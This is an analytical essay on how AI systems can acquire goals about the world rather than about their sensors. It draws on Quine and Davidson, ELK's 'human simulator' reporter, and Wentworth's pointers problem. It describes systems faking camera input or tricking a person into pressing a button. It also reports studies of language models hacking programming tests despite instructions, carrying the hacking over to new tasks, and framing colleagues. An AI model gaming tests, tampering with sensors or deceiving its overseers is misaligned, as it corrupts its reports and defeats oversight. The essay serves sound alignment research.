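*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "generalizable environmental goals" among eight open research problems. Its example is a system meant to make sure that someone gets lunch. The system has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food in the room. Taylor and colleagues suggest picking one state of the system's model in which there is certainly a sandwich, for instance because the system watched someone put it there. They would then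 summarize each state by a short list of numbers, its features, and have the system score a state by how close its features are to those of the sandwich state.

The features have to separate a real sandwich from a good fake. Taylor and colleagues compare three states:

- In state A, there is a sandwich in the room.
- In state B, there is a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button.
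- In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world that will always look exactly like state A.

A and B produce the same readings now, but moving the camera would reveal that the picture in B is flat. So features that help predict what the system would observe after various actions should differ between A and B. C is harder to distinguish from A, because no future action will produce a different reading.

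Taylor and colleagues suggest also looking at the past. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still have backed out and seen an empty table, so that earlier state should have features quite unlike A's. If the designers also require features to change slowly, C must be close to the earlier state and therefore far from A. Suppose the earlier state is 10 units from A and features may move by at most 2 units per step. Then C is at least 8 units from A. They say the idea needs more work, and the limit seems to leave a loophole. Five steps of 2 units would cover the whole distance, so the features might drift back to A's while the system stayed in the virtual world.

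State C resembles the case of the man who wakes up in a vat. Davidson judged that man to be mistaken because of how he had learned his words. Taylor and colleagues likewise use the system's history to distinguish two states that its future readings could never distinguish.

### Two reporters that agree on every label

These proposals assume that the designers can give the system a goal about its environment. Usually they have to teach the goal by example, and people label the examples by looking through the camera. When nobody tampers with the camera, it shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is there. "Keep the diamond" and "keep the picture" therefore fit all the examples without tampering equally well.

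Christiano and colleagues consider a more careful method. Part of their system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. To predict that a robber will put up a false picture, the predictor must represent the robber's action in some form. They would therefore train a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, including some clumsy attempts at tampering.

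Two reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

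| What happens | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond is there | There | There |
| The robber openly takes the diamond | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber takes it and leaves an obvious fake picture | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber takes it and leaves a fake that no person could detect | It is gone | Gone | There |

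The obvious fake rules out a reporter whose answers depend only on the picture, but not one whose answers depend on what people would conclude from it. People cannot label the last row correctly. If they labeled it anyway, they would say the diamond was there, and training would favor the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the labels prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that it would. The problem resembles that of the red lamp and the stuck sensor, except that here it is the trainers who cannot tell the two apart, and the predictor may represent the difference. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler case in which the researchers know the answer in advance. They trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without stating it,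 though the word never appeared in its training data or instructions, and then compared ways of uncovering the word.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, proposes examining why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. In the honest examples, the usual reason is that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If the predictor forecasts a diamond for some other reason, the owners should be suspicious. This approach relies on usual causes, as the distal theorist did with the man at the window.

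The proposal even covers a robber who swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. No later photograph could show the difference, but the copy is there because someone made it rather than because the original stayed put. Quine's penny was similar, since only its history could identify it. However, the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought that finding the explanations for large models might be impossible.

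*Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses a different approach, in which an agent does whatever people would approve of at each step rather than planning to maximize their approval overall. The owners would presumably not approve of feeding the camera a false picture. But the agent needs a reliable model of what people approve of, and it may perform worse than a rival that plans ahead. Christiano and colleagues also expect people to be unable to understand many of the vault system's actions, which makes it hard to judge them one by one.

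### The pointers problem

Even a system that honestly reported its beliefs would have to relate them to what people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of people they will never meet. He calls these latent variables, parts of a person's model of the world that are not observations. People care about how these things really are, not about their own estimates of them. Wentworth asks what in the world, or in an AI system's model of it, corresponds to such a variable.

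One of his examples has the same structure as the vault. An AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain mass killings, which the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of them. The system may then learn to prefer worlds where killings happen but are not reported.

The distal theorist has to choose one cause of "Gavagai" from a long chain. Wentworth starts with something in a person's model and has to find out whether anything in the world corresponds to it. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy. Quine distinguishes "unicorn" from "goblin" by the stimulations that would prompt each word, but that does not help here, because the person wants happy ghosts, not the experience of seeing them.

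An AI system's model may also be very unlike a person's. The system may predict badly if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may not include the things the person values. Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable at least in some cases, because a pattern such as "tree" recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could recognize that examining one tree tells you something about others. This hope is reasonable for trees and diamonds, but it is less clear how far it extends, since Ludwig objected to Davidson that a creature with different senses might divide up its surroundings differently.

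In a comment on the post, another researcher argued that no one should settle such cases from outside. People already have ways of dealing with it when they discover that something they valued does not exist, and an AI system could learn which of these they endorse.

### Models that pass the test without doing the task

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many language models to write programs. The model attempts a task, an automatic test checks the result, and training makes behavior that passes the test more likely. The test plays the role of the camera. Reward hacking here means passing the test without doing the task.

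MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards during such training later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four public-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They trained the models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses.

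In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them under most of the training settings. In another version, the instructions did not mention the weaknesses, but the models had earlier trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Both Olmo models learned to hack the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

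The wider bad behavior was less consistent. In the version with documents, the Olmo models' average rate across the evaluations ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Much of this came from a single evaluation of whether a model would frame a colleague, where one run reached 65 percent. Compared with models trained in the same way but with the weaknesses removed, the larger Olmo model clearly behaved worse, while the result for the smaller one was less certain. In a third version, which combined the instructions with the documents, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved better than its comparison models.

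*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether reward hacking carries over to new tasks. It trained three models in an environment that allows reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. All three models hacked more often on HumanEval after the training than before it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3 percent to 38 percent.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines whether training a model to have a particular character prevents reward hacking. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b and character-trained versions of it further practice on hackable tasks. They then used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by writing special cases for the tests. Character training did not prevent the hacking. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where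 the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

### What reward hacking shows about a model's goal

These studies show that training on a test can produce models that satisfy the test but do the task poorly, not that the models have reward as their goal, as AIXI does. For a language model, the reward is usually a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. The model doesn't have to receive that number as input or have any concept of it. HumanEval gives no training reward, so the Qwen model's behavior there came from dispositions it already had.

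There are at least three possible explanations for why a model hacks a test. It may have the goal of passing tests. It may be acting from a habit that training strengthened, with no further goal. Or it may take the test to be the best statement of what the user wants. The last explanation is less likely in that experiment because the models were instructed not to exploit the weaknesses, though training could have taught them to ignore such instructions.

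Gui prefers to explain the behavior as a habit, calling it a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments where answers did leak. Some models kept trying after their first attempts failed, which might suggest a goal, but training could have taught them a whole series of attempts. *Countdown-Code* reports that the models hacked HumanEval in different ways than they had in training. This is evidence against a habit of repeating one particular trick, but not against a more general habit.

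A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. In some of their runs, Golechha and colleagues found models that reasoned honestly about the problem but still hacked the test in their final answer. Experiments that distinguish between the explanations would be more informative. A researcher could tell a model that passing the test no longer counts, or make the usual shortcut fail while leaving another route to the same result. Either experiment would be like riding in the car with the man in the color-reversing glasses to see whether he brakes when he says the light is red.

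Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly under a proximal goal either. A program's tests are files on a computer, and whether they pass is a fact about the world outside the model. A model that aims to make them pass therefore has an environmental goal, though not the one its designers wanted. It differs from Ring and Orseau's agents, which falsify their own input. Everitt and colleagues likewise distinguish tampering with the reward process from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen rule to earn a reward its designers did not intend. Some of the behavior in the reward hacking studies, such as writing special cases for the tests, is gaming.

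### Choosing a goal and interpreting a speaker

The comparison with Quine and Davidson fails in an important respect. They asked what a speaker's words mean and what supports the speaker's beliefs, while the designers of the vault system are choosing what to reward. The speaker already uses "Gavagai" in some way, so a linguist who translates it as "Rabbit" when it means "Warthog" has made a mistake about the speaker. If the designers reward the picture, they give the system a goal they will regret, but they make no mistake about what it means by "diamond." An argument that meaning is distal therefore does not show that goals should be. The designers should prefer a goal about the world because they want to keep the diamond.

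The choice of goal also doesn't settle where the evidence is. In the opening example, the system gets all its information through its sensors whether its goal is about the picture or the diamond. Quine could accept a goal about the world without changing his theory of evidence.

After training, the designers have to work out which goal the system has acquired, which is a question more like Davidson's. But his method starts by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are much like the interpreter's, and a similar assumption about goals would be risky here. If the designers assumed that the system shared their goal, its behavior would seem to confirm this for as long as the camera's picture was accurate, even if its goal was only to get the right picture.

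This seldom causes trouble with people, because outside thought experiments a speaker comes across a stuffed rabbit in a field only by accident. But an agent rewarded for the picture will look for ways to produce it, and faking it may be the easiest. The designers of the vault system therefore have to expect counterfeits, which Quine's linguist could explain away as rare exceptions.
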